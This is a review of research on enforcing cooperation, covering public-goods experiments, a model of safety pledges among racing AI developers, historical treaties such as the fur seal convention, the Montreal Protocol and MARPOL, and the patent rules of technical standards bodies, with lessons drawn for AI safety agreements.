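In an experiment by McEvoy, Murphy and colleagues (2008), coalition members could break their commitments and had to pay for enforcement. They provided less of the public good as a result, partly because many did not comply. Provision rose significantly when the rules required everyone to join before a coalition could form. The experimenters imposed that rule, so the result doesn't show that groups would choose it.

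In *Enforcing Compliance with Environmental Agreements in the Absence of Strong Institutions*, Cherry and McEvoy (2013) tested refundable deposits. People who joined an agreement paid a deposit and got it back if they kept their commitment. If too few joined, everyone got their money back and contributed as they liked. The results were nearly fully efficient when the agreement required everyone to join. When it required only some, deposits were far less effective and sometimes disruptive. One likely reason is that a deposit discourages members from cheating but does nothing to stop people from staying out.

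Enforcement has to deter cheating, and members have to be willing to carry it out, as McEvoy (2013) points out in *Enforcing compliance with international environmental agreements using a deposit-refund system*. Members will be more willing to keep a cheat's deposit than to resume a race, because keeping the deposit does them much less harm.

Deposits could also replace some monitoring. In Gan's example, inspectors need a 32 percent chance of finding a breakout in time. If a side that cheated also lost a deposit worth 1.3, a 20 percent chance would be enough, and each side's monitoring cost would fall from 0.86 to 0.50. The parties would still have to agree on who holds the money and decides when someone has forfeited it. For rival governments, that may be as hard as agreeing on inspectors.

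#### One common minimum or separate pledges?

Schmidt and Ockenfels (2021), in *Focusing Climate Negotiations on a Uniform Common Commitment Can Promote Cooperation*, compared three ways to negotiate. Their 500 participants played five rounds in groups of four, with new partners each round. In the main experiment, members differed in how much money they had and how much they gained from a shared project. They could stay out of the talks, and those who joined had three minutes to negotiate.

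In one design, each negotiator made a separate pledge. In another, they had to agree unanimously on a list of contributions tailored to each member. In the third, each proposed a common minimum and the lowest proposal became binding on all, so nobody had to give more than they proposed, and whoever proposed the least could raise everyone's contribution by proposing more.

| Average contribution, as a share of the best possible | Promises enforced | Promises not enforced |
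|---|---|---|
| Separate pledges | 45% | 34% |
| Tailored agreement | 48% | 34% |
| Common minimum | 83% | 52% |

Tailored agreements did badly because only 43 percent of those negotiations succeeded. When negotiators did agree, they committed to 87 percent of the best possible level. When all four members were identical, the tailored and uniform designs did about equally well, at 58 and 57 percent. This suggests that a common minimum works better when people differ because it gives them one number to agree on.

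Standard theory predicts that nobody will contribute when promises are not enforced. People contributed anyway, but less than they had promised. Groups with a common minimum promised 78 percent of the best possible level and gave 52 percent, while people who made separate pledges promised 65 percent and gave 34 percent. Even without enforcement, the common minimum did slightly better than the other two designs did with enforcement.

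The participants were mostly students who earned about 20 euros each, so the gap between promises and conduct could be much larger among companies with billions at stake. The form of negotiation may still matter for AI developers, because they also differ in resources and each could dispute its own terms in a tailored deal. They could instead negotiate a common minimum, such as a share of compute for safety research. But the lowest proposal binds everyone, so one reluctant developer could reduce the minimum to almost nothing. Schmidt and Ockenfels therefore suggest that climate negotiators might start with a club of major countries and bring in others later.

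### Safety pledges in a technology race

In *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*, Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2022) ask when pledges would work among competing AI developers. In their model, two developers race for a large prize. A safe developer pays for precautions and moves at speed 1. An unsafe one skips them and moves at a faster speed, s, but may lose all its gains in a disaster. Developers tend to copy whichever strategy has been doing well rather than calculate the best one, and the model tracks which strategies spread.

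Without pledges, the result depends on the probability of disaster and on s, the speed of an unsafe developer relative to a safe one. Two safe developers do better than two unsafe ones if the probability of disaster is above 1 − 1/s, but safe behaviour spreads by itself only if that probability is above 1 − 1/(3s). If unsafe developers are 50 percent faster, these limits are 33 and 78 percent. Between them is a dilemma zone, where unsafe behaviour spreads even though both developers would be better off if both were safe.

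Han and colleagues then let the developers sign a pledge to be safe. It takes effect only if both sign, and a signatory that breaks it can face a sanction that slows it down. A developer that refuses to sign faces no sanction, but a rival that wanted the pledge will respond by racing. The refuser therefore loses the main benefit of refusing, which is competing against a rival that takes precautions.

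Above the dilemma zone, developers act safely with or without pledges. Inside it, pledges need sanctions, because otherwise a developer can sign, wait for its rival to take precautions and race ahead. Either the other signatory or an outside institution can impose the sanction. In one simulation, punishment cut a cheat's speed from 1.5 to 0.5 and the punisher's by 0.3. With those values, the most common strategy in the lower part of the dilemma zone was to sign, keep the pledge and punish anyone who broke it. When punishing slowed the punisher as much as the cheat, some developers signed pledges they did not intend to keep.

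Below the dilemma zone, most developers refuse to sign and take risks openly. Han and colleagues count this as a success because a rule that punished every unsafe developer would slow innovation that benefits both developers. But in their model, only the careless developer loses its gains in a disaster. If a disaster also harmed rivals or the public, safety would be the better outcome at lower levels of risk, and letting developers opt out would be harder to justify.

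The model also assumes that someone can slow a cheat down. Han and colleagues suggest targeting the cheat's public reputation, which would work only if customers, staff or investors cared enough to leave. Sanctions become more important as the number of competitors grows, because the range of risks at which safe behaviour spreads by itself disappears. Pledges alone would then not be enough, even when the danger is high.

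## Which treaty obligations have held?

Governments have used treaties to limit free-riding and cheating for more than a century, usually with no court able to enforce them. Under treaties on fur seals, the ozone layer, oil pollution and banned weapons, each party could gain by violating the agreement while the others complied, as it could under an AI safety agreement. The treaties differed in what the parties promised, how a breach could be detected, and what a party lost by leaving.

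### Fur seals

The northern fur seal breeds on a few islands in the North Pacific and spends the rest of the year at sea. Around 1900 the United States owned the largest breeding grounds, the Pribilof Islands off Alaska, and Russia owned most of the others. Hunters on land could take young males, which the herd could spare because one bull mates with many females. Canadian and Japanese crews shot seals at sea, where they could not choose their targets. Many seals sank before a boat reached them, and when a nursing mother died, her pup starved on shore. The hunters would have earned more in total if everyone had hunted on land, but a crew that stayed in port only left more seals for the others.

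In 1893 an arbitration tribunal barred American and British ships, including Canadian ones, from hunting fur seals within 60 miles of the Pribilof Islands. The ruling did not bind Japan, so Japanese crews hunted close to shore, and the herd kept shrinking.

In 1911 the United States, Russia, Japan and Britain, acting for Canada, agreed to ban sealing at sea across most of the North Pacific. In exchange, the United States and Russia each promised 15 percent of the skins from their islands to Japan and 15 percent to Canada. Japan, which had one small breeding island, promised 10 percent of its skins to each of the other three. The United States also paid Japan and Britain $200,000 each in advance, because the herd needed time to recover before it could supply many skins.

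A sealing ship needed a port and a buyer, so the four governments could detect breaches without watching the whole ocean. They closed their ports to sealing ships and refused to import skins that lacked an official mark. Because London was the centre of the sealskin trade, the import ban also removed most of the profit from sealing for ships from countries that had not signed.

A party that left would lose its share of the harvest. After the first 15 years, leaving would also free the others from their commitments to restraint, because one party's notice would end the convention for everyone. The convention therefore depended on all four parties, like an agreement that takes effect only if everyone joins.

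The Pribilof herd grew from roughly 200,000 animals to well over a million. The convention lasted until Japan gave notice in 1940, complaining that the seals were damaging its fisheries. The four countries signed a similar treaty in 1957.

The 1911 North Pacific Fur Seal Convention banned hunting seals at sea, which increased the harvest enough to cover the shares that went to Canada and Japan. The convention also had the advantage that sealskins had to pass through customs. An AI agreement would lack this advantage, because a company can sell access to an AI model in almost any country without shipping anything.

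### The ozone layer

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), once common in refrigerators and spray cans, damage the ozone layer, which shields the earth from ultraviolet light. In the 1987 Montreal Protocol, industrial countries promised to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the 1990s, and poorer countries got ten more years. The protocol would take effect only after at least 11 countries, accounting for two thirds of world consumption, had ratified it, so it could hardly begin without both the United States and Western Europe.

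The Montreal Protocol required parties to report each year what they produced and traded. They also had to stop importing CFCs, and later products containing them, from countries outside the protocol. Barrett (1999), in *International Cooperation and the International Commons*, credits the threat of losing this trade with deterring countries from staying out. Once many countries had joined, each of the rest did better inside than outside, so the decision to join became an assurance game, even though cutting CFCs remained a prisoner's dilemma.

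Threats to restrict trade are often empty because they hurt the country that carries them out. Barrett argues that leakage made this one credible. If only some countries cut production, the industry would move to the others, so the countries making the cuts had their own reasons to restrict trade with the rest. The same might be true of AI developers that agree to slow down, since they would lose customers to any company that did not. But they could cut such a company off only from things they or their governments control, such as advanced chips.

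In 1990 the parties to the Montreal Protocol agreed to phase out CFCs completely and set up a fund to cover poorer countries' costs. Barrett estimates that such payments, on their own, have virtually no effect on how much cooperation countries can sustain, because someone then has to make the rich countries pay. In his view, the payments helped by making the threat of trade restrictions fair. Without them, the threat could have forced countries with no interest in protecting the ozone layer to cut their emissions at their own expense.

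Barrett also thinks that a treaty able to stop countries from leaving gets compliance "free-of-charge". The worst thing a member can do is behave as if it had never joined. If the other members would carry out a punishment big enough to deter that, they would also carry out the smaller punishments needed to deter smaller breaches, since these are easier to carry out. After the Soviet collapse, for example, Russia said it would not meet its deadline for ending CFC production. The parties hinted that they would restrict its trade, and Barrett reports that the hint worked.

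Scientists detected another breach because CFCs end up in the air. In 2018 they reported that emissions of CFC-11 had been rising for several years, and they later traced much of the increase to eastern China. Emissions fell again after the discovery.

Parties to the Montreal Protocol have phased out 98 percent of ozone-depleting substances, according to *Lessons for COP30*, an article by the news site Earth.Org. Luck also helped. Roginko (1994), in *Domestic Compliance with International Environmental Agreements*, points out that replacements for the older CFCs could be more profitable than the CFCs, which gave producers a reason to support the phase-out. AI developers have no similarly profitable substitute for a faster model.

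### Oil from tankers

After delivering its cargo, a tanker fills some of its empty tanks with seawater as ballast and washes out the others. Captains used to pump the oily water overboard before they reached the next port. *International Regulation of Intentional Discharges of Oil into the Ocean* (Mitchell 1995) reports that about 0.4 percent of the cargo went with it. That came to 400 tons on an average voyage, and at least a million tons a year for the world's tankers.

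Governments tried two ways of stopping tankers from discharging oil at sea. One was to limit how much a ship could discharge, first in a 1954 treaty and later in MARPOL, the 1970s convention on pollution from ships. Within 50 miles of a coast, a discharge must leave no visible trace of oil. Elsewhere, a tanker may release at most 60 litres per mile, and no more than 1/15,000 of its cargo capacity over a whole voyage. For a tanker that used to discharge 0.4 percent of its capacity, the voyage limit is a cut of about 98 percent.

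MARPOL also required owners to install specific equipment. Large tankers built before 1980 needed either ballast tanks that never carry oil or a system that washes the cargo tanks with crude oil instead of water. Those built from 1980 to 1982 needed the separate ballast tanks, and later ones needed both.

The discharge limits looked easier to comply with than the requirement for separate ballast tanks. Oil companies supported the limits, and careful handling could save $17,000 worth of oil per voyage. The tanks added $5 million to the price of a tanker and $1,500 to the cost of every voyage, and most shipping states objected to them. Those states accepted the requirement largely to avoid an American proposal for double hulls, which would have cost even more.

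Tanker owners obeyed the expensive equipment rule but not the limit on oil discharges. *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?* (Downs, Rocke and Barsoom, 1996) cites Mitchell's finding that from 1954 to 1978 discharges ran at three to thirty times the legal limit or more. Mitchell described compliance with the equipment rule as "almost perfect".

Mitchell, in *Regime Design Matters* (1994), attributes the difference in compliance to the design of the two rules, because they applied to the same countries over the same period and both gave owners strong reasons to cheat. Independent shipowners probably had little incentive to save oil through careful handling, since it belonged to someone else.

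Catching an illegal discharge usually required a plane or patrol ship to be nearby when it happened. Only the country where a ship was registered could prosecute it for discharging too much oil per mile. Inspectors at a loading port could tell that a tanker arriving with clean tanks had dumped its oil, but they worked for oil exporters, who had less reason to check than the countries whose beaches the oil reached.

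Missing ballast tanks were visible in any port and even in the shipyard. The port could hold the ship until it no longer posed a threat, which cost the operator about $20,000 a day, so 250 days of detention would cost as much as the tanks. Ports also applied the rule to ships from countries that had not joined MARPOL, so owners gained little by registering elsewhere. Mitchell adds that the equipment rule relied on existing port inspections and prevented most violations instead of punishing them afterwards.

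Illegal discharges continued. *Marine Pollution* (2000), a report by the US government's audit office, counted almost 2,400 confirmed cases of foreign ships illegally discharging oil, garbage and other harmful substances into American coastal waters between 1993 and 1998. The count covers all types of commercial ships, so it is weak evidence about tankers in particular.

Roginko notes that equipment rules are simpler to check than rules about results, but that they stop companies from finding a cheaper way to achieve the same result. For AI, an equivalent rule would require data centres to fit power meters or tamper-resistant processors, in addition to promising not to train certain models. Such a rule could become outdated much faster than one requiring ballast tanks.

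### Biological and chemical weapons

The Biological Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1975, bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons. It has no inspectors. A party that suspects another can complain to the UN Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto an investigation. A party can leave with three months' notice and no set penalty.

The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention required little change from the United States, because President Nixon had already given up biological weapons in 1969. The Soviet Union signed it and then expanded a secret weapons programme that employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Western governments doubted this but had no right to inspect the plant, and Russia did not admit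 to the programme until 1992.

From 1995 to 2001, the parties to the Biological Weapons Convention negotiated over adding inspections. The United States rejected the draft, arguing that it would not catch cheats and could expose military and commercial secrets. Coe and Vaynman describe this trade-off between detecting cheating and protecting secrets. *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids*, a law article about controls on made-to-order DNA, predicts that governments will still find it hard to agree on new obligations.

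The Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997, has its own inspectorate, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). Parties must declare their stockpiles and factories, destroy the weapons under inspection, and admit inspectors to chemical plants that could make more. They may not sell certain chemicals to countries outside the convention. This trade restriction won support from parts of the chemical industry, including American companies that lobbied the Senate to ratify the convention.

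By July 2023 the parties to the Chemical Weapons Convention had destroyed all their declared stockpiles, more than 72,000 tonnes. The United States alone spent tens of billions of dollars on this work, so the convention changed what some governments did.

The Chemical Weapons Convention did less about weapons that governments had not declared. Syria joined in 2013 and gave up about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, but OPCW investigators later concluded that its air force had used sarin and chlorine in 2017. The other parties responded by suspending Syria's voting rights in 2021. Any party can demand a surprise inspection of any site in another party's territory, but none did so in the convention's first 25 years.

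The two treaties also cover different kinds of weapon. An army needs tonnes of a chemical weapon, while a laboratory can grow a biological one from a tiny sample, often with the same equipment that makes vaccines. This makes chemical weapons easier to inspect, which may be one reason governments agreed to inspections of them. AI shares features with both kinds. Training a leading model takes a large stock of chips, which are hard to hide, but the finished model is like a microbe in that anyone with a copy can make more.

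### Do treaties usually work?

These famous cases may not be typical. *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects* (2022), by Steven Hoffman and colleagues, covers treaties in every field. According to Hoffman's article for Democracy Without Borders, the team searched 11 databases, went through 24,096 records and found 224 studies that measured a treaty's effects. They then statistically combined the results of the 82 better studies.

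Only treaties on trade and finance consistently had their intended effects, while most treaties in other areas did not. Of the features negotiators can choose, only enforcement mechanisms seemed able to make these other treaties more effective. The successful treaties appeared to work by changing what governments considered normal behaviour, rather than through the slower process of changing their laws.

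The study's conclusion often appears beside the total number of existing treaties, more than 250,000, but the team could include only treaties that someone had already evaluated statistically, which probably favours those with good data. The enforcement finding also rests on comparing different treaties, and governments may accept enforcement mainly where they already intend to comply. Poirier and Hoffman's policy brief, *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, rightly claims only that enforcement "could" make treaties more effective.

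Trade may be the exception because a country can answer a breach by raising tariffs against the offender alone. A country that answers a neighbour's air pollution by polluting in return harms everyone. Breaking a pacing agreement looks more like pollution, because a developer that resumes the race in response adds to the danger for all the others. Hiding accidents is closer to the trade case, because the others can respond by shutting out only the offender.

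### Does high compliance mean that a treaty works?

Studies of compliance are more encouraging than the findings of Hoffman's team, since most countries keep most of their treaties. Downs and colleagues accept this but doubt that it means much, because countries may mostly sign treaties that require little of them. They imagine a school board member who wants to know whether cutting rehearsals has harmed the school orchestras. She counts the wrong notes at 15 concerts in her own district and 15 in a district with no cuts, and finds equally few, but the orchestras with less time to rehearse may have chosen easier music.

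Governments avoid treaties they expect to break. Downs and colleagues therefore look at a treaty's depth, meaning how far it requires countries to depart from what they would have done without it. A shallow treaty needs little enforcement because countries gain little by cheating.

In one example, two countries each charge tariffs of 100 percent and could agree to lower them. If one cheats, the other goes back to high tariffs for some time. Both value a payoff in the next period at 95 percent of its value now. As the agreed cut gets deeper, the gain from cheating grows faster than the gain from the treaty. A 5 percent cut holds if the punishment lasts two periods, but no cut deeper than about 37 percent holds even if the punishment lasts forever. By the same reasoning, AI developers might keep to a mild slowdown for fear of a short race, while a drastic slowdown could fail even under the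 threat of a permanent race.

#### Was anything given up?

Most of the evidence that Downs and colleagues collect fits the view that states keep treaties that require little change from them. The SALT II treaty, for example, let the American and Soviet nuclear arsenals grow by 50 to 70 percent. Downs and colleagues also cite economists, including Barrett, who argued in 1994 that the Montreal Protocol added little to what countries would have done anyway, and they note that most of the cuts in CFC emissions came before ratification. That criticism applies better to the protocol's early years than to the complete phase-out that followed.

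Governments strengthened enforcement as trade agreements became more ambitious. Under the GATT trade rules, a country that lost a dispute could veto the ruling, and the parties authorised sanctions only once. The World Trade Organization, which replaced GATT in 1995, adopts rulings and approves retaliation automatically unless every member objects.

The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which limited the size of warships, was demanding but had no enforcement, and it fared badly. Downs and colleagues describe it as the most ambitious arms control agreement ever and the one with the most violations. The United States converted two battle cruisers into aircraft carriers of about 36,000 tons when the limit was 33,000. One Japanese cruiser exceeded its announced size by 20 percent. American officials missed most of Japan's violations, and detecting the others achieved little because domestic politics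 kept officials from responding to many of them.

#### The case for helping instead of punishing

Other scholars think punishment matters little. Chayes and Chayes, in *On compliance* (1993), argue that governments tend to comply with what they sign, and that breaches often have causes other than a decision to cheat, such as ambiguous treaty language, a shortage of money or staff, or rapid economic or social change. They therefore recommend clearer rules, ways to settle disputes, financial and technical help, and openness about what everyone is doing. They don't expect perfect compliance, only enough for the treaty to work.

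Roginko's review of the research supports part of this. Governments often fail to file even the treaty reports that take little effort, which is hard to explain as an attempt to exploit other governments. Many governments also have to change the behaviour of thousands of companies and farms that they barely control. Chayes and Chayes are also right to warn that one act of retaliation can set off a long series of others. False alarms have the same effect in Green and Porter's cartel model.

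Downs and colleagues reply that this doesn't fit the cases where cheating was profitable. The countries that most often broke fishing agreements were rich enough to monitor their own fleets, but saw little reason to hold their fishermen to rules that other countries would ignore. In trade, governments usually broke the rules because domestic industries wanted protection.

The two sides differ more in tone than in substance. Chayes and Chayes value openness partly because a government that expects to be found out gains less by cheating. Downs and colleagues concede that new ideas, technology and prices have done more for cooperation than all enforcement and dispute settlement combined, although negotiators cannot easily control these factors. Both explanations fit Russia's trouble with the Montreal Protocol, since Russia was short of money and also faced a threat to its trade. Dai's *Information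 Systems in Treaty Regimes* suggests another reason the absence of written penalties can be misleading. Some American–Soviet arms agreements had none, but each side expected the other to respond to a serious breach.

Lack of capacity is a weak explanation for noncompliance by AI developers, because companies that can build frontier models can also count their chips and file reports. Ambiguity is a more serious risk, because nobody has settled what counts as holding back. Evaluators and smaller deployers may need practical help, so an agreement could reasonably assist some members and penalize others.

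#### Fewer members or weaker terms?

Downs and colleagues suggest that a treaty might admit only countries that will rarely want to break it. The members could then set higher standards and enforce them. When wide participation lowers the total cost, as it does for climate change, Barrett prefers a shallow treaty that everyone joins. He adds that members can still free-ride when everybody signs, by agreeing to do too little.

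Excluding developers likely to cheat from an agreement to limit the speed of AI development would be risky, because the developer most likely to break it may also be the one whose absence does the most damage.

### What the lasting obligations have in common

| Obligation | Where a breach shows up | What a cheat or outsider loses | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| No sealing at sea | Ports and the skin trade | A share of the harvest, access to buyers | Held for 30 years |
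| Phasing out CFCs | Trade records, air samples | Trade with members | Held, and became stricter |
| Limits on oil discharges | The open sea, often unseen | Usually a small fine, if caught | Widely broken |
| Tanker equipment | Any port or shipyard | The use of the ship | Almost universally met |
| No biological weapons | Laboratories that nobody inspects | Nothing automatic | A major party cheated for years |
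| No chemical weapons | Declared sites, which inspectors visit | Trade in some chemicals | Declared stocks destroyed, some hidden weapons used |

Breaches of the obligations that held were visible in places the offender could not avoid, such as ports or customs offices. Often the people who could see a breach could also act on it. An inspector who noticed that a tanker lacked the right tanks could keep it in port, while the American officials who learned of Japan's oversized cruisers had no comparable response ready.

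Members also got benefits that governments could withhold from outsiders. Restraint alone benefits outsiders too, which is why stable coalitions tend to be small. The benefit was skins under the fur seal convention, trade under the Montreal Protocol and the Chemical Weapons Convention, and access to ports under the tanker rule.

The treaties include payments only where some parties had much more to give up than others. Without payment, Canada and Japan would not have stopped sealing, and poorer countries would have had little reason to give up CFCs. Tanker owners complied without being paid. Entry thresholds seem to matter less than the theory of minimum participation would suggest, since the Biological Weapons Convention had one too. A threshold helps a treaty get started but does not help detect cheating afterwards.

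Six obligations are too few to show which feature led governments to comply, and governments did not choose the features at random. They may have accepted trade limits on CFCs because large producers already expected to profit from the substitutes, and inspections of chemical weapons because most countries no longer wanted such weapons. The tanker rules are the best evidence, because the same governments applied two different rules to the same ships. Even there, the stricter rules had a powerful sponsor. *Intentional Oil Pollution* (Mitchell 1993) links the strengthening of the regime to the United States replacing Britain as the leading country. The United States wanted change much more than Britain did and had more power to get it.

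Barrett criticises the negotiators of the Kyoto climate protocol for setting targets first and giving little thought to participation and enforcement. He thinks they should have worked out what they could enforce, then chosen targets. The drawback of doing this with AI developers is that the commitments easiest to enforce may be ones they would have kept anyway. Even if every leading developer signed an agreement within a week and none ever broke it, that would not show that the agreement had changed any of their plans.

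## Why do members keep the rules of standards bodies?

A phone made in Korea can play music through headphones made in Denmark because both manufacturers followed the same technical specification. Competing companies write many such specifications together, in organisations called standards consortia or standards bodies. Membership is voluntary and most governments do not require anyone to follow the specifications, yet most members follow them.

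Standards bodies usually ask little of their members. Members disclose or license the patents needed to follow the standard, and they accept the body's decision-making procedure. Some bodies also require members to pass a test before putting the standard's name on a product. Members may compete on everything else.

### What members agree to

The patent rules guard against hold-up, in which the owner of an essential patent waits until other companies have built products around the standard and then demands a high price for a license. A patent is essential if nobody can follow the standard without infringing it.

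#### Free licences for the web

The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) maintains HTML and other web standards. Under the W3C patent policy, a company that joins the working group writing a standard must license any of its patents that are essential to the standard free of charge to anyone in the world, including non-members, for as long as the patents last. Leaving W3C later does not end this commitment.

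At W3C, a company can see what it is committing to before its patent commitment takes effect. After the first public draft, it has 150 days to exclude particular patents by naming them and the parts of the standard they affect. If it resigns within 90 days of that draft, it has no licensing obligations for that standard. An exclusion at this stage does little harm to the other members, because they can still design around the patent or drop the work. Patent owners also have some protection, since they may suspend the licence of anyone who sues them over patents essential to a W3C standard.

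According to Computerworld's *W3C seeks royalty-free standards*, W3C's Daniel Weitzner defended the royalty-free policy by citing a company that had asked for royalties on its technology in a standard for privacy policies. He said this had discouraged many people from working on the standard, since one company would get the money.

#### Disclosure at the IETF

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's basic protocols, asks for less. Engineers take part as individuals. Under *Intellectual Property Rights in IETF Technology* (Bradner and Contreras, 2017), they must disclose any patent they know of that belongs to them or their employer and may cover the technology under discussion. Nobody has to search for patents, and no owner has to license one.

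The IETF's patent disclosure rule covers patents that an engineer would be expected to know about because of their job, so an employer cannot avoid disclosure by keeping its engineers ignorant. Engineers whose employers forbid disclosure have to stay out of the discussion. If an engineer takes part and hides a patent, the IETF can sanction them, and a court might refuse to enforce the patent.

Patent disclosure alone can be enough because the group can still choose another design. IETF groups generally prefer technology that is free of patent claims or comes with a free licence, and the National Academies' *Patent Challenges for Standard-Setting in the Global Economy* (2013) confirms that they often consider disclosures. Patent owners respond to this preference. In *An Empirical Study of the Effects of Ex Ante Licensing Disclosure Policies*, Contreras (2011) counted 481 patent disclosures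 at the IETF from 2007 to 2010, and 59 percent included a promise of free licences, which no rule required.

#### Bluetooth's tested products

Members of the Bluetooth Special Interest Group (SIG) license their essential patents to one another without charge. The licence covers only those parts of a product that follow the specification and have passed the group's qualification process (Bluetooth SIG, *Bluetooth Patent/Copyright License Agreement*, 2016). A member that skips the process loses both its protection against patent suits and its right to use the Bluetooth name. Non-members get no licence, even if they never use the name (Bluetooth SIG, *Do I need to be a member*).

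The agreement also discourages lawsuits and departures. If a member with no essential patents sues another over a Bluetooth-compatible product, the member it sued can start charging it royalties, backdated to the alleged infringement. A member that leaves keeps its licences for existing specifications but gets none for new ones.

Bluetooth SIG finds violations mostly by checking records and shipments. Its staff audit members at random, and customs officers check products against a public database of qualified products, according to its *Trademark License Enforcement Program* (2024). Officers can seize a product that is missing from the database, much as ports under the fur seal convention refused unmarked skins. A member that ignores the group's notices for 75 days faces a board vote on suspension, after which staff may report its unqualified products to retailers.

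### Why leaving a standard rarely pays

Suppose ten firms can each follow a common standard at a cost of 2.5, and each follower gains 1 for every other firm that follows it. If all ten follow it, each gets 9 − 2.5 = 6.5, while a firm that leaves gets nothing because its products no longer work with the others'. The earlier example of ten parties deciding whether to hold back used the same cost and benefit, but a party that left still benefited from everyone else's restraint.

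| Members | Standard: staying | Standard: leaving | Restraint: staying | Restraint: leaving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.5 | 0 | 1.5 | 3 |
| 7 | 3.5 | 0 | 4.5 | 6 |
| 10 | 6.5 | 0 | 7.5 | 9 |

The more firms follow a standard, the more a firm loses by leaving it. But a standard with fewer than four followers is not worth following, so a situation in which no firm follows it is also stable. Choosing a standard is therefore an assurance game with many players.

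Farrell and Saloner (1985), in *Standardization, Compatibility, and Innovation*, show that firms may keep an old standard even if they would all prefer a new one, because each is unsure how much the others want to switch and is willing to follow but not to lead. In *Coordination Through Committees and Markets* (1988), they consider two firms that want different standards but would rather share either one than have none in common. The firms can negotiate in a committee, or one can go ahead and hope that the other follows. The committee is slower but produces a common standard more often, and the firms do better with it even after allowing for the delay.

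Firms also choose which body to join. In *A Model of Forum Shopping* (2006), Lerner and Tirole describe a company seeking a standards body's endorsement for its technology. If the technology is strong, users will accept it with a lenient body's endorsement. If it is weak, the company has to go to a stricter body and make more concessions to convince them. High compliance with a body's rules therefore depends partly on who joins, as Downs and colleagues argued about treaties.

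Large firms have less to fear from incompatibility. *Network Externalities, Competition, and Compatibility* (Katz and Shapiro, 1985) finds that firms with big existing networks tend to oppose compatibility, because their customers already have plenty of others to connect with. In the 1990s Microsoft shipped its own version of the Java programming language, and some programs written for it did not run on other systems. Sun, which owned Java, had to sue to stop it.

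### How Rambus profited from a standard

Rambus designs memory technology and earns its money by licensing patents. In the early 1990s it joined JEDEC, the standards body for memory chips, while members were working on a standard called SDRAM. Rambus was seeking patents that would cover the chips, without telling the other members. It left in 1996 and demanded royalties from manufacturers after they had adopted the standard.

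The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) ruled in 2006 that Rambus had deliberately misled the other members of JEDEC, who wanted to know about patents before they chose a design. In *Opinion of the Commission on Remedy* the following year, the FTC's chair, Deborah Platt Majoras, restated the finding that Rambus had unlawfully monopolised the markets for four technologies in JEDEC's standards. The FTC linked the deception to JEDEC's adoption of SDRAM and its successor, DDR, but not to the later DDR2.

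Rambus still won in court. In an earlier case, a federal appeals court had found JEDEC's rules too unclear to hold Rambus to them, although, according to *FTC Reverses Itself, Blasts Rambus for Creating Unlawful Monopoly*, the judges accepted that Rambus believed it was breaking them. The D.C. Circuit then overturned the FTC's decision in *Rambus Incorporated v. Federal Trade Commission* (2008). According to the law firm summary in Troutman's *Antitrust*, the court reasoned that if JEDEC would have chosen the same technologies anyway, the deception may have deprived members of a promise of reasonable royalties, but that alone did not harm competition.

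Rambus made no chips for the standard, so it had no compatibility to lose. The manufacturers could not abandon the standard without making their chips useless in everyone else's computers, which gave Rambus leverage over them. Compatibility keeps firms using a specification, but it does not make them honest about patents. Patent rules therefore need their own penalty and have to be clear enough for a court to apply.

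### VITA's advance price rule

VITA is a small trade association whose members make rugged computers for uses such as radar and medical scanners. Several companies had demanded unexpectedly high royalties for patents that its standards needed, two of them after promising reasonable terms. VITA therefore wrote a stricter rule, which the US Department of Justice's *Response To VMEbus International Trade Association (VITA)'s Request For Business Review Letter* (2006) describes in detail.

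Members of a working group must name their essential patents and declare the highest royalty they will charge, within 60 days of the group's formation and again within 15 days of a published draft. They can lower the figure later but not raise it. If they don't declare a patent they know about, they must license it for free. A manufacturer that receives a late demand for royalties can point to the missing declaration, so the penalty requires no inspectors or fines.

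Competitors who discuss prices risk breaking antitrust law, so the standards body VITA banned any negotiation of licence terms at its meetings, after asking the Department of Justice to review the rule. The department replied that it had no present intention of challenging the rule. AI developers worried about the legality of a safety agreement could ask for a similar review, though regulators would look less favourably on a limit on output than on a rule about disclosure.

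Members approved the rule in January 2007 by 35 votes to 2, with 12 abstentions. Motorola, one of the two opponents, left. Critics predicted that other members would leave too and that standards work would slow down. To test this, Contreras compared VITA with the IETF and with IEEE, an engineers' association that had made similar declarations optional.

VITA lost 16 members in 2007 and gained 8, but its director attributed every departure except Motorola's to causes other than the rule, and in 2010 it gained a net 21 members. Contreras found no measurable harm to the number or quality of standards. Of the members who answered a survey, 93 percent said that royalty information mattered in deciding whether to approve a standard. The average time to approval rose by a third, from 979 to 1,298 days, compared with a fifth at the IETF, but VITA's approval times had been rising before the rule.

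The evidence is weak because members made only seven declarations in four years, most of the standards approved in that time had begun before the rule, and the survey left out companies that had quit. The comparison with IEEE is more informative. Six of VITA's seven declarations stated a royalty above zero, while only two of IEEE's 349 patent disclosures did. Companies that intended to charge for their patents almost never named a price unless the rules required it.

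Few other bodies have copied VITA. *Standard-Essential Patents* (Lerner and Tirole, 2015) suggests that this is because standards bodies compete for companies with valuable technology, and those companies prefer bodies that do not make them commit to a price. A strict body therefore has to offer its members something they cannot get elsewhere.

### Codes without compatibility

Many industries have codes of conduct that do not make their products more compatible. In 1984 a gas leak from a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the chemical industry's reputation. The American trade association responded in 1988 with Responsible Care, a set of codes on pollution, accidents and relations with neighbours. Members had to adopt the codes, but in the early years the association did not require outside audits or expel anyone for falling short.

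King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, compared the toxic emissions of members and non-members of the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme from 1987 to 1996, allowing for the size and type of their plants. Members improved no faster than non-members, and some evidence suggested they improved more slowly. Dirtier companies were more likely to join, which makes sense if those with the worst records had the most to gain from the programme's reputation.

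Later research complicates this result. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger estimated in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (2013) that membership raised a plant's pollution, weighted by toxicity, by about 16 percent. But their *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (2013) found that membership cut the likelihood of accidents by about two thirds. One plausible explanation is that members followed the parts of the code that also protected them, since an explosion can destroy the company's own plant, while much of the harm from emissions falls on its neighbours.

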